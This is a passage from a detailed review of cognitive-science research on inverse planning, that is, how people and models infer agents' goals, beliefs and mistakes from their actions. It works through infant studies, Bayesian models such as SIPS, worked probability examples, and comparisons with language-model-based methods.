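There is also some evidence that the looking-time results replicate. Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, ran four sets of studies both in person and over video calls, including one on whether infants expect agents to minimise costs. Overall, the two methods gave comparable results. Liu was one of the researchers, though, so this is not an independent replication.

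A related finding has replicated less well. In 2012, Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds who had watched a hand grasp one of two objects looked ahead to the same object after the two had swapped places. The infants seemed to be predicting the hand's goal. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (Ganglmayer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study in several laboratories and found that infants instead expected the hand to follow its old path. *Infants generate goal-based action predictions*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study and classes it as a failure.

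The two sets of results can both be right, because they come from different measures. Looking time shows how an infant reacts to an action that has already happened, while a glance ahead shows what the infant expects before it happens. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* used both measures in the same experiment and found that they can give different results. An infant might recognise a wasteful jump on seeing it but be unable to work out in time where a hand is going.

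Inverse planning is supposed to work on unfinished actions. Most of the looking-time studies instead make the goal obvious and test which path the infant expects, which is ordinary planning from goal to actions. Baker and colleagues do cite experiments in which infants inferred a goal from an action and its surroundings. But the evidence that infants expect efficiency is stronger than the evidence that they use it to identify a goal early.

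### Blocks, burritos and tugs-of-war

In the mazes, one route was better than another only if it was shorter. Three studies from 2026 test inverse planning in richer scenes, where physics and social conventions also affect which actions make sense.

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) uses animations similar to Heider and Simmel's film. Two shapes push objects, block each other or work together, and a physics program determines what happens when they collide. The cardboard triangles of 1944 had no goals, but a planning program moves these shapes towards one of 36 possible goals, so viewers' inferences about the goals can be right or wrong.

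The researchers showed 100 of these animations to 200 people, with 20 people watching each one. People identified the goals correctly 78% of the time and whether the two agents were friendly, neutral or hostile 89% of the time.

The researchers' model simulates what would happen given possible goals, relationships and strengths for the agents, and compares the results with the animation. Its inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. A neural network trained on the animations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an inverse planner without detailed physics all scored below 0.6.

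The tug-of-war scenes help explain why. When two agents pull an object in different directions, they and the object move together, which can look like cooperation. The neural network misjudged the relationship in every scene where the agents competed for an object. The new model usually recognised the rivalry, but it identified the goals in these scenes only 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It often inferred that one agent just wanted to get in the other's way. The model could also improve overall, since the average judgments of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relationships.

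In September, *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* extended the idea of cost to include social discomfort. In one story, two people buy a burrito and can either both take bites from it or find a knife to cut it in half. Sharing bites takes less effort but is awkward for two people who barely know each other. In the model, this discomfort shrinks as the relationship becomes more intimate.

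In six experiments with 1,554 people, readers of such stories judged how much the pair wanted the food, how close they were, or how hard it would have been to avoid the awkward option. If the two were on formal terms, sharing bites was stronger evidence that they wanted the burrito. If they were very hungry or there was no knife nearby, sharing bites was weaker evidence that they were close.

The model's predictions correlated with people's changes of opinion at 0.991 and 0.987 for food and 0.988 for other situations, such as sharing a sleeping bag or lending someone an unlocked phone. One alternative model, a standard inverse planner with no social costs, hardly responded to the relationship. Another treated risky sharing as a direct sign of intimacy. Its predictions went in the right direction but could not account for hunger or a missing knife.

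These correlations are high in large part because each point averages about 320 ratings. The researchers also adjusted part of the model after seeing where its first version went wrong. In a more demanding test, they applied the weights for desire, effort and discomfort from the food stories to the other situations, and the correlation was still 0.977.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, November 2026) tested how people interpret building with blocks. Participants saw a hand take hold of one or two blocks and judged which of two structures the builder was aiming for. In other trials, they saw the blocks before and after and judged which first move the builder had made. The paper's model plans with a simulated body and gravity, and assigns a higher probability to plans that need less energy. It can find plans such as pulling out one block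 to make the others drop into place.

The model's correlation with the judgments of 60 participants was .88 over both tasks. In a separate experiment, people judged whether the builder had used one hand or two, and the correlation was .93. In both cases the model did better than a planner without gravity, simple rules based on the number or positions of the blocks, and ChatGPT v5. The first result comes from only 17 distinct problems. It also excludes 23 other people who answered repeated problems inconsistently, under a rule the researchers had set in advance.

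The AI systems in these comparisons are no longer the latest, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The comparisons with simplified versions of the same planner are more useful for understanding people, because they show which component matters.

### Could people be doing something simpler?

To identify an agent's goal, an observer has to consider its surroundings as well as its movement, since the same steps past a wall suggest a different goal when the wall has a gap. Some psychologists think instead that people read goals from cues in the movement itself, such as a sudden change of speed or one shape closing in on another. Such cues clearly matter, and the review *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that newborns a few days old prefer to look at shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. But this preference may only help them pick out what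 is an agent.

Another possibility is that people have learned from long experience which actions go with which goals. The failures of the neural network and of the direct-sign model count against simple versions of this idea but don't rule out better ones. Ying and colleagues note that a network could learn to give the same answers as the full Bayesian calculation, but almost instantly. Learned associations may also supply part of the inference. In the burrito study, a language model generated a list of what else the pair could have done and rated how risky and tiring each option was, and the inverse planner then used that output.

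A third account is that observers put themselves in the agent's place and use their own ability to plan to work out which goal would have led them to act that way. Psychologists call this *simulation* and contrast it with having a theory of how agents behave. Baker and colleagues accept that their models fit either view. They suggest measuring how people themselves plan in a situation and checking whether this predicts how they interpret others. If it does, someone who always takes a roundabout route should be less surprised when others do.

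Studies of infants also test whether inferring a goal depends on one's own experience. Earlier research suggested that babies do not see a reach as aimed at a goal until they can reach for things themselves. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) used five experiments with 117 infants to test another possibility, that young infants assume a reach has some goal but are unsure what it is. Woo concluded that infants can infer these goals without first-hand experience. That counts against the idea that understanding starts from one's own actions, but not against every form of simulation, since infants might be able to plan a reach before they can carry it out.

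Supporters of inverse planning have a more general reply to all three accounts. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a mind solves from the procedure it uses and the brain tissue that carries out the procedure. Shah and colleagues place their model at the first level. They claim that people's answers match certain probabilities, but not that people search through every possible plan to reach those answers. Ying and colleagues likewise doubt that people run their model's many simulations when they take in a scene at a glance, and think simple rules may often be enough.

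This reply makes the theory more believable, but it also narrows what the theory explains. An observer who calculates and one who relies on learned shortcuts may agree about every familiar scene but disagree about a strange one. A good match with people's judgments on ordinary mazes therefore doesn't show whether people calculate or use shortcuts.

Response times provide some evidence about the procedure people use. Shah and colleagues found that people answered faster when the model favoured one option more strongly, with correlations of −.54 in the first block experiment and −.59 in the one about hands. The model also accounted for more of the variation in response times than people's own ratings did. This suggests the model captures something about how hard each judgment is, although a person using shortcuts might also hesitate when two options are close.

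## What if the agent is misinformed, plans only a few steps ahead or makes mistakes?

The models described so far assume that the agent knows the whole scene and plans well. An observer using them must explain every detour as random error or a sign of another goal, such as a stop on the way. But people also take detours because they didn't know a shop was closed, or because they forgot their keys and had to go back.

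*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hungry student. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes come to his campus, but there are only two parking spots. As he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, where he finds the Lebanese truck. Then he turns round and goes back to the Korean truck.

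People who watch this usually conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. An observer who assumes that the student knows everything can't reach this conclusion, because such a student would have known that the Mexican truck wasn't there. That observer would have to treat the walk as a long series of mistakes, or suppose that the student wanted Lebanese food and changed his mind on arrival.

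### Inferring beliefs and desires together

To allow for ignorance, Baker and colleagues replace the Markov decision problem with a *partially observable* one (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the world and acts on its beliefs about the rest. The agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs accordingly, and then chooses an action by softmax choice. The observer reverses all of this at once. For a single action, Bayes' rule becomes:

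P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

*Percepts* are what the agent sees. The first factor on the right is the familiar likelihood, except that it now depends on what the agent believes. The second factor describes how the agent learns from what it sees, the third describes what it can see from where it stands, and the last is the prior.

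In the example, the student's desires are how much he values eating at each truck, and every step takes a little effort. If he liked Korean food best, the walk would be wasted effort. If he liked Lebanese food best, he might have gone round the building but would not have come back. If he liked Mexican food best but was sure the far spot was empty, he would have had no reason to look. The whole path makes sense only if he liked Mexican food best and thought the Mexican truck might be there. He must also have preferred Korean food to Lebanese, since he walked back for it with a Lebanese truck in front of him.

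*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to a maze where a player needs a key that may be in any of several boxes. For each possible move, the player works out how much effort it would take to reach its goal if the key were in box 1, box 2 and so on. It then averages these estimates, giving more weight to the boxes it thinks are more likely to hold the key.

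An observer can track how the player's beliefs change. In one example, the player walks away from box 1 and opens box 3, so it probably expected to find the key there. Box 3 is empty. The player then walks past box 2 to box 1, which suggests it now thinks the key is more likely to be in box 1 than box 2.

This inference takes more work because the observer has to consider every combination of goal and belief. Ying and colleagues limit the possible beliefs to the ways of dividing a few equal shares of probability among the boxes. With three shares, there are 10 possible beliefs for three boxes and 220 for ten.

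### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues tested their model against the judgments of 16 people, who watched short animations of a student walking around a campus. The display showed which parts of the scene he could see. After each animation, participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had believed about the far parking spot before setting out. The researchers varied the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the route.

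They compared the ratings with their full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations over 73 scenarios.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The agent knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rule based on the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The first two alternatives show that a model needs both uncertainty and effort to explain what people infer about beliefs. The movement rule assumes that an agent wants whatever it walks towards and believes that thing is there. It matches people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model does, but it does much worse on desires. Its predictions also mostly fall into two clusters, while people's ratings are more graded.

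The 0.91 for desires is also based on less variety than the 73 scenarios suggest. They fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. People's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type, and the model did not predict the small differences. The researchers also left out five scenarios because no rational agent would have taken those paths, so the results don't cover behaviour that would make no sense even for someone who was misinformed.

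The second experiment is a harder test of the movement rule. Its 176 participants knew that the agent liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian. They could not see the three food carts and had to infer their locations from his route. The Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed.

In one scenario, the agent can see the north spot from the start. He walks until he can also see the west spot, then goes back to eat at the north one. Nearly everyone inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west, an arrangement that fits his path only if the Afghani cart was closed. Across all the scenarios, the full model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.91. None of the alternatives exceeded 0.63, even though one of them, the movement rule, had 48 adjustable weights.

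People can use this kind of inference in practice. In the treasure hunt from *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, players had to find which wizard held an amulet. They could explore for themselves or pay less to watch another player who already knew. On one map, they watched for 2.86 steps on average. When the researchers added two more wizards, they watched for 7.0 steps, because it took longer to tell which wizard the other player was heading for. Overall, people watched slightly longer than the model predicted. The researchers suggest that players may have wanted to make sure the last step they saw wasn't a mistake.

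### Agents that plan a few steps at a time

An agent can know everything it needs to and still make mistakes, because finding a good plan takes effort. Softmax choice doesn't capture this, since it makes an action's probability depend only on how good the action is, not on how hard it is to find.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. When the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, it settles for the blue one. An observer who ignores the difficulty of planning might wrongly conclude that the agent's preferences had changed.

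Jacob and colleagues therefore jointly infer what an agent wants and how far ahead it plans. They tested this on five simulated agents in mazes, each with a different planning limit. Their method predicted the agents' next moves correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a softmax model, and it recovered the planning limits almost perfectly. The test was easy in one respect, because the agents planned in the way the method assumed.

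*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a *bounded planner*, an agent that plans a little way ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again. Each time it plans, there is a random limit on how many possible situations it can examine. The limit averaged 38 in the main tests.

For each situation it could examine next, the planner adds the distance to it and a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. It usually picks one with a low total, but not always. When its budget runs out, it follows the route to the last situation it examined and plans again from there. It also plans again if something unexpected happens.

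In one of the test environments, a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, the agent wants one of three gems. Some of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. If the agent's rough estimate of distance ignores the doors, the agent may use its only key on the first of two doors in front of the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first. This plan looks good for the next few steps but leaves the agent unable to reach the gem.

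### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

To infer the goal of a bounded planner exactly, an observer would have to add up the probabilities of every plan it might have made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), which keeps a limited number of guesses and revises them as the agent moves. Each guess, or *particle*, consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. The algorithm works as follows:

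1. **Sample goals.** The program draws goals from the prior and gives each particle an empty plan. With three gems and ten particles per gem, it starts with 30 particles of equal weight.
2. **Extend plans where necessary.** If a particle's plan has run out, or doesn't cover the current situation, the program runs the bounded planner with a new random budget and adds the result to the plan. Otherwise it leaves the plan alone.
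3. **Compare the plans with the agent's behaviour.** Each plan predicts where the agent should be after its latest action. The program multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the actual observation, given that prediction. With the settings in the paper, a particle that is wrong by one square loses a factor of about 3,000 relative to one that is right.
4. **Resample.** When a few particles hold most of the weight, the program makes copies of them and drops most of the others. It can also try changing a particle's goal, or rewriting its plan from around the point where it stopped matching the agent's behaviour. This lets it bring back a goal that it had dropped too early.

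The program repeats the last three steps after every action. At any point, the probability of a goal is its particles' share of the total weight. If the particles for the blue gem hold 60% of the weight, the blue gem has a probability of 0.6.

Extending plans only when they run out saves a lot of computation, because the program doesn't have to find a complete route to every goal in advance. The bounded planner also changes what the observer can infer when an agent turns back. Suppose the agent walks past a key, opens a door, and then goes back for the key. Under softmax choice, undoing earlier steps is a fairly common accident whatever the goal, but under SIPS the return is strong evidence that the agent has made a new plan and needs the key.

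### How well does it work?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four environments: the gem puzzle, a taxi picking up a passenger, a block-stacking task with five possible words to spell, and a simulated attack on computer servers with 20 possible goals.

They compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which computes a softmax policy for every goal before processing any observed actions. Because this often took too long, they also tried a version that was given the test paths in advance. An older method, plan recognition as planning, compares the best plan that continues the agent's actions with the best plan from the start. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked goal was correct three-quarters of the way along the path. The first number in each cell is for optimal paths and the second for suboptimal ones.

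| Environment | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with paths known in advance | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67% / 67% | 92% / 92% | 100% / 79% | 100% / 100% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 80% / 70% | 33% / 33% | 87% / 75% | 100% / 83% |
| Block words | 80% / 97% | 60% / 53% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 100% |
| Server attack | 100% / 80% | 5% / 5% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

SIPS easily beats ordinary Bayesian IRL in three of the four environments, but mainly because IRL could not finish its calculations. IRL scores no better than chance on the gems and the servers. When it is given the paths in advance, it does about as well as SIPS or better in most cases. Plan recognition is the most accurate method throughout.

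SIPS's advantage in this table is therefore speed. In the gem puzzle, it took about 3 seconds to start, compared with 55 minutes for ordinary Bayesian IRL. Plan recognition needed up to 30 times as much computation per step. The suboptimal paths also somewhat favoured SIPS, because they came from the same kind of bounded planner that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. On paths made by five people, its top guess at the same point was right 79% of the time for gems and 73% for words.

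The case for the bounded planner itself comes from plans that fail, which most of these environments don't allow. When the agent wasted its only key on the way to the blue gem, SIPS correctly identified the blue gem as its goal. Bayesian IRL favoured the red gem even after the agent got stuck, and plan recognition ended up rating all three gems equally likely. Plan recognition assumes that the agent can still reach its goal, so it can't explain the actions of an agent that has made its goal unreachable.

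In a pilot study with ten paths, six of them suboptimal or failed, SIPS's correlation with people's judgments was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. The difference is large but comes from very few people (eight according to the main text, five according to the supplement).

### Three kinds of mistake

Poor planning is only one way to make a mistake. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, distinguish three:

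- **A mistaken goal.** Someone who means to spell "pear" with lettered blocks misremembers the spelling and builds "paer". In the model, the agent's goal sometimes changes to a similar one and may later change back.
- **A mistaken plan.** Someone leaves the house without thinking about keys. This is the bounded planner again.
- **A mistaken action.** Someone drops a block in the wrong place. In the model, the agent occasionally does something random instead of the next action in its plan.

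How long a mistake lasts can help an observer tell whether the agent planned badly or made an error in carrying out the plan. Someone who takes one step out of the door and turns back for their keys may have planned to take them and failed to do it. If they get all the way to the bus stop first, they probably forgot to include the keys in their plan.

Alanqary and colleagues showed people a mixture of good and mistaken paths and asked them to judge the goal at several points. After exclusions, the gem experiment had 18 participants, and an experiment with lettered blocks had 27. The full model's correlation with people's average judgments was 0.87 for gems and 0.86 for blocks. Overall, it matched people better than a softmax choice model or versions that left out one kind of mistake. The researchers fitted each model to the same judgments, which favours models with more parameters, but the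 full model also did well with most other parameter settings.

Individual cases show most clearly how people's inferences differed from the softmax model's. When an agent wasted a key on the first door in front of the red gem, people immediately recognised that it wanted that gem, although they knew the agent could no longer reach it. The softmax model instead raised the probability of the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. When another agent built "paer", people inferred "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the stack. The softmax model assigned higher probability to words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to make from "paer" than "pear" does.

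The full model did not match people best on every kind of mistake. Models without bounded planning did slightly better on mistaken actions, and in the block task some simpler models also did slightly better on mistaken plans. Planning mistakes in that task took only one or two actions to undo, so random error explained them well enough. A richer model of planning is most useful when a mistake lasts long enough to look deliberate.

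People could also infer goals without fully understanding the agent's mistakes. When asked about the last two paths they had seen, they noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem task and 70% in the block task, but correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time.

### One wrong turn, several explanations

Each kind of error the agent might make gives the observer another possible explanation for its actions, so the same actions become weaker evidence about its goal. We can see how much weaker with the earlier grid, where the agent seemed almost certain to be going to A because it walked three steps north instead of using a gap in the wall that led straight to B.

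Now suppose the agent may not know about the gap and can't see it from its path. An agent that is going to B and thinks the wall is solid is as likely to walk north as one going to A. The table shows the probability of A after the same three steps, again with β = 1 and equal priors for the two goals.

| Chance that the agent doesn't know about the gap | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 |
| 5% | 0.95 |
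| 20% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

Further actions can help. If the agent walks round the wall, passes A and continues to B, the observer still has to explain why it went the long way. An agent that doesn't know about the gap is about 250 times as likely to take the three steps north as one that knows about it but keeps making slips. An observer who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the agent didn't know about the gap should now favour that explanation over slips by about 60 to 1.

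The agent might also have set out for A and changed its mind. The most useful evidence for distinguishing that from a false belief would be what the agent could see at the start. If the gap was in plain view, a change of mind is more likely, but if a hedge hid it, the agent probably didn't know about the shortcut.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, asked people to explain a similar detour. Someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café, passing a noodle shop that is closed. He may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or he may have avoided the shorter route because it goes past a doughnut shop and he didn't trust himself to resist. Forty people wrote their own explanations of this route, and another 31 explained a route that ended at a doughnut shop. For both routes, the three most common kinds of explanation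 were the three the researchers' model favoured.

Allowing for temptation can reverse a conclusion about what someone prefers. In a third experiment, the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model without temptation infers that he prefers doughnuts, but the model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that he prefers the café. Of 50 participants, 54% also judged that he prefers the café. That is too close to an even split to show that people generally reason this way, but it suggests that many don't just count choices.

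A proof also shows that, in general, behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from its irrationality. Some limitations are hard to detect even with a realistic model of them, because they leave few traces in behaviour. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who tended to overlook certain objects, such as patches of ice. They first tried to explain one driver's behaviour with standard inverse reinforcement learning, allowing for noise and an extra reward for driving on ice. The best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver and largely avoided one of two patches that the driver crossed about equally often.

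Banerjee and colleagues then used a model that allows for limited attention. It could usually infer how strongly a driver tended to overlook ice or traffic cones, but it was much less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so high that even drivers who tended to overlook them usually paid attention when one was in the way.

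## Where do the candidate goals come from, and can the inference keep up with events?

An observer who uses inverse planning needs a list of goals the agent might have, and has to work out how an agent with each goal would act. In most of the examples so far, the task came with a short list, such as three places in a maze or three gems behind locked doors. Someone who sees a neighbour carry a ladder across the road has no such list. The neighbour may be planning to clean gutters, rescue a cat or return the ladder to its owner.

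The list of candidate goals is called the *hypothesis set*. Shortening it saves computation, because each goal requires solving a separate planning problem, but may exclude the agent's actual goal.

### How quickly the work grows

The maze in Baker and colleagues' study has 153 squares, with up to nine choices on each (eight neighbouring squares, or staying put). Storing the value of every choice on every square takes an observer about 1,400 numbers per goal. That makes about 4,100 for three goals and 138,000 for a hundred, which a computer can easily handle.

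Inferring goals gets harder when the scene contains movable objects, because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly. Six lettered blocks on a table can form 4,051 arrangements of towers, and ten blocks can form about 59 million. An observer can't calculate a value for every arrangement, so it has to search for a plan from the current one. The number of plans to search can also grow quickly. An agent with four possible moves at each step has over a million possible sequences of ten moves, although a good planning program avoids trying most of them.

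Goals multiply too if an agent can have several at once. If a person may or may not be running each of 20 errands today, there are over a million possible combinations. Changes of mind are easier to handle. Three goals and ten steps allow 59,049 different histories of goals, but in M2, the model in which the goal can change, the observer only has to update three probabilities after each step. Nobody knows a similar shortcut that works for every combination of errands.

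### Running a planner twice for each goal

One way to save work is to plan only around the actions the observer has seen. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) shows how to do this with ordinary planning software. This is the plan recognition method that ranked the true goal first most often in the comparison with Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

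For each goal g, the planner runs twice. It finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the right order, and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference in cost is

Δ(g) = cost of the cheapest plan with the actions − cost of the cheapest plan without them

and the likelihood of the actions is

P(actions | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(g)))

If including the actions makes no difference to the cost, the likelihood is 0.5. It falls towards 0 if including them makes that goal more costly to reach, and rises towards 1 if avoiding them does. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors as before.

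We can try this on the open grid from earlier, with A at (3,3), B at (3,0), β = 1 and equal priors. The agent starts at (0,0) and steps east, then north. An agent going to A needs six steps whether or not it begins this way, so Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. An agent going to B needs five steps if it begins this way and three if it doesn't, so Δ is 2 and the likelihood is 0.119.

P(A | east, north) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.119) = 0.81

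The softmax calculation gave 0.74. After the step east alone, the new method gives B a probability of 0.64, against 0.62 before.

The answers differ partly because the new method looks only at the shortest plan of each kind and ignores how many plans there are. There are 20 shortest routes to A, and six of them begin with a step east and then a step north. An agent picking one of these routes at random would begin this way 30% of the time, not 50%. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation. In return, the observer doesn't need to see every action, because a plan can include the observed actions with others in between.

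The method still needs two planning runs per goal, so a block-stacking task with 20 possible words needs 40 runs. With half of the agent's actions visible, a planner that always finds an optimal plan took about 24 minutes per case on the computers of the time, and the true word always ranked first or tied for first. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but the true word ranked at the top only 54% of the time. A third planner, which kept improving its plans until time ran out, took four minutes and matched the slow planner's accuracy.

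Faster planning helps the inference keep up with events, but the program still can't consider a word outside its list of twenty.

### Letting the actions suggest the goals

People seem to think of possible goals for an agent as they watch it act. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) model this as guessing some goals from the agent's latest actions, then using inverse planning to discard the ones that don't fit.

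In the Block Words task, observers guess which word an agent is spelling as it stacks lettered blocks. They know only that it is an English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, between 145 and 807 words are possible.

Suppose the agent puts "i" on top of "nk". An observer might well think of "pink". If the agent then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" no longer makes sense as a goal, because the agent has just covered the letter it would need next. An observer who guesses from the letters alone would miss this, since "pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink".

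The model extends SIPS, which keeps a small collection of weighted guesses. After each action, it does the following:

1. It proposes a few new words. Usually it completes the tower that the agent has just added to, using statistics about which letters tend to follow which. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the agent may have been moving a block out of the way, so the model looks for words that use the blocks underneath.
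2. It gives each new word a weight, which depends on how common the word is and how well a plan to spell it explains all the actions so far. It divides this by the probability of proposing the word in the first place. Otherwise, words that come to mind easily would get an unfair advantage.
3. As in SIPS, it updates the weights of its older guesses and mostly keeps the ones with more weight.

Proposing only a few goals at each step takes much less computation than testing them all. If a bounded planner examines 100 situations per goal at each step, testing 807 words over ten steps means examining 807,000 situations. A model that proposes two words per step considers at most 20 words in total, although it also has to check each new word against the earlier actions.

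Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the model on 100 people, each of whom watched eight of 16 scenarios. The video paused at several points, and people could type in as many guesses as they liked or remove old ones. A correct guess earned a bonus, which shrank as the number of guesses grew.

The researchers scored each model by how much its guesses overlapped with people's, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical). The new model scored 0.35 when it kept only two guesses. Bayesian inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and guessing from the letters alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other, so the model falls well short of what is achievable.

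These gaps are small, and the scenarios designed to separate the models are more informative. In one, the agent put "m" on top of "f". People and both inverse planning models then favoured "take" over "make" and "fake", but the letter-guessing model did not. In another, the first few moves suggested the wrong word. People held on to "atom" and "custom" for too long, and so did the new model with two guesses. With more guesses, the model mostly avoided this mistake, so it became more accurate but less like people.

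The choice of which responses to exclude favours the theory. The researchers dropped 175 of the 800 responses, 139 of them because the person added guesses but never removed any, which they reasonably took as a failure to follow instructions. But the model predicts that people remove guesses that no longer fit, so the exclusions may have left out some people who don't.

The model also depends on information about which letters go together. Outside word games, an observer would need similar knowledge about everyday life, for example that someone who boils a kettle may want tea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest getting this knowledge from language models, which are trained on many descriptions of everyday activities.

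### Language models and short programs

A language model can take over different parts of the calculation. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), it replaces the planner by estimating how probable the agent's next action is, given a goal, a belief and a situation. Bayes' rule then uses these estimates to update the probability of each candidate goal.

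Large language models know a lot about the world but not much about how people behave in this particular test, and retraining them is expensive. The researchers therefore trained a small model on 1,000 simulated videos and used it to correct a large one:

corrected probability ∝ large model's probability × (trained small model's probability / untrained small model's probability)

If training doubles the small model's probability that someone looking for wine will walk to the cabinet, the large model's probability for that action also doubles before rescaling.

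The test has 600 questions about 134 videos of a person searching a simulated apartment. Half the questions are about the person's goals and half are about their beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and models that had both the video and a text description.

| | Goals | Beliefs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.5 | 97.5 | 93.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues' planner | 76.9 | 87.1 | 81.3 |
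| Best earlier method, also Bayesian | 73.3 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4V answering directly | 34.7 | 55.3 | 44.0 |

The correction matters more than the size of the model. Without it, the same large model scored 69% within the Bayesian method, below a much smaller model that had received the training. The full system also scored about 80% on scenes moved to unfamiliar settings such as a medieval castle. GPT-4V is now an old model. Each question also included the candidate goals and beliefs, so the planner did not have to generate them.

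Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, instead use a language model to write the hypotheses, which are short computer programs rather than goals. The programs specify what the agent does in each situation. When someone steps onto a crosswalk, we can predict the next few seconds from a routine ("wait for the green light, then go") without knowing where they are headed.

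Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write 30 Python programs that might explain the actions so far. Each program predicts one action at a time, with a small allowance for error, and gains or loses probability according to how often it is right. ROTE then predicts the agent's next action by a vote among the programs, weighted by their probabilities.

The researchers tested ROTE on a grid with coloured blocks, where agents followed one of ten scripts, such as patrolling the walls or carrying a green block to a corner. They also tested it on people acting out the scripts and on AI agents doing chores in a simulated house. The table shows how often each method predicted the right action, using the best of three small language models for that method.

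| Agents | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| AI agents doing chores, next step | 54% | 33% | 5% |

AutoToM is an inverse planner that uses a language model to suggest goals and beliefs. It scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which suggests that the software was failing to produce usable answers, so its poor results are weak evidence against inverse planning. On the grid, random guessing among the six possible actions would be right about 17% of the time, and neither AutoToM nor the language model alone did better than that at predicting people. The comparison therefore shows that ROTE works better than two methods that barely worked here, but gives little evidence of how ROTE would compare with a good planner that had a suitable list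 of goals.

Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict what the human players would do, and ROTE was about as accurate as they were overall. ROTE did better on repetitive routines like walking in an L-shape, while people did better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. That fits the idea that we use routines for some behaviour and goals for the rest. People had an advantage, though, because they first saw three examples of the agent's behaviour.

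A program that has captured a routine takes very little compute to run, and it can predict many steps ahead without consulting the language model again. But it may not help when circumstances change in a way the routine doesn't cover. For example, an observer who knows that the player wants the pink blocks in the corner can predict a detour around a new wall, but a program that only repeats the player's earlier moves can't unless it includes a route planner.

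### What the speed of human judgment implies

People often recognise a goal within a second or two. This speed is harder to explain than it looks in light of computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

A problem is *tractable* if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square. If the work doubles with each extra item, even small problems soon become impractical. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) gives the example of a computer that takes 25 milliseconds to solve a problem of size 50 when the work grows with the square of the size, but would take about 357 years if the work doubled with each item.

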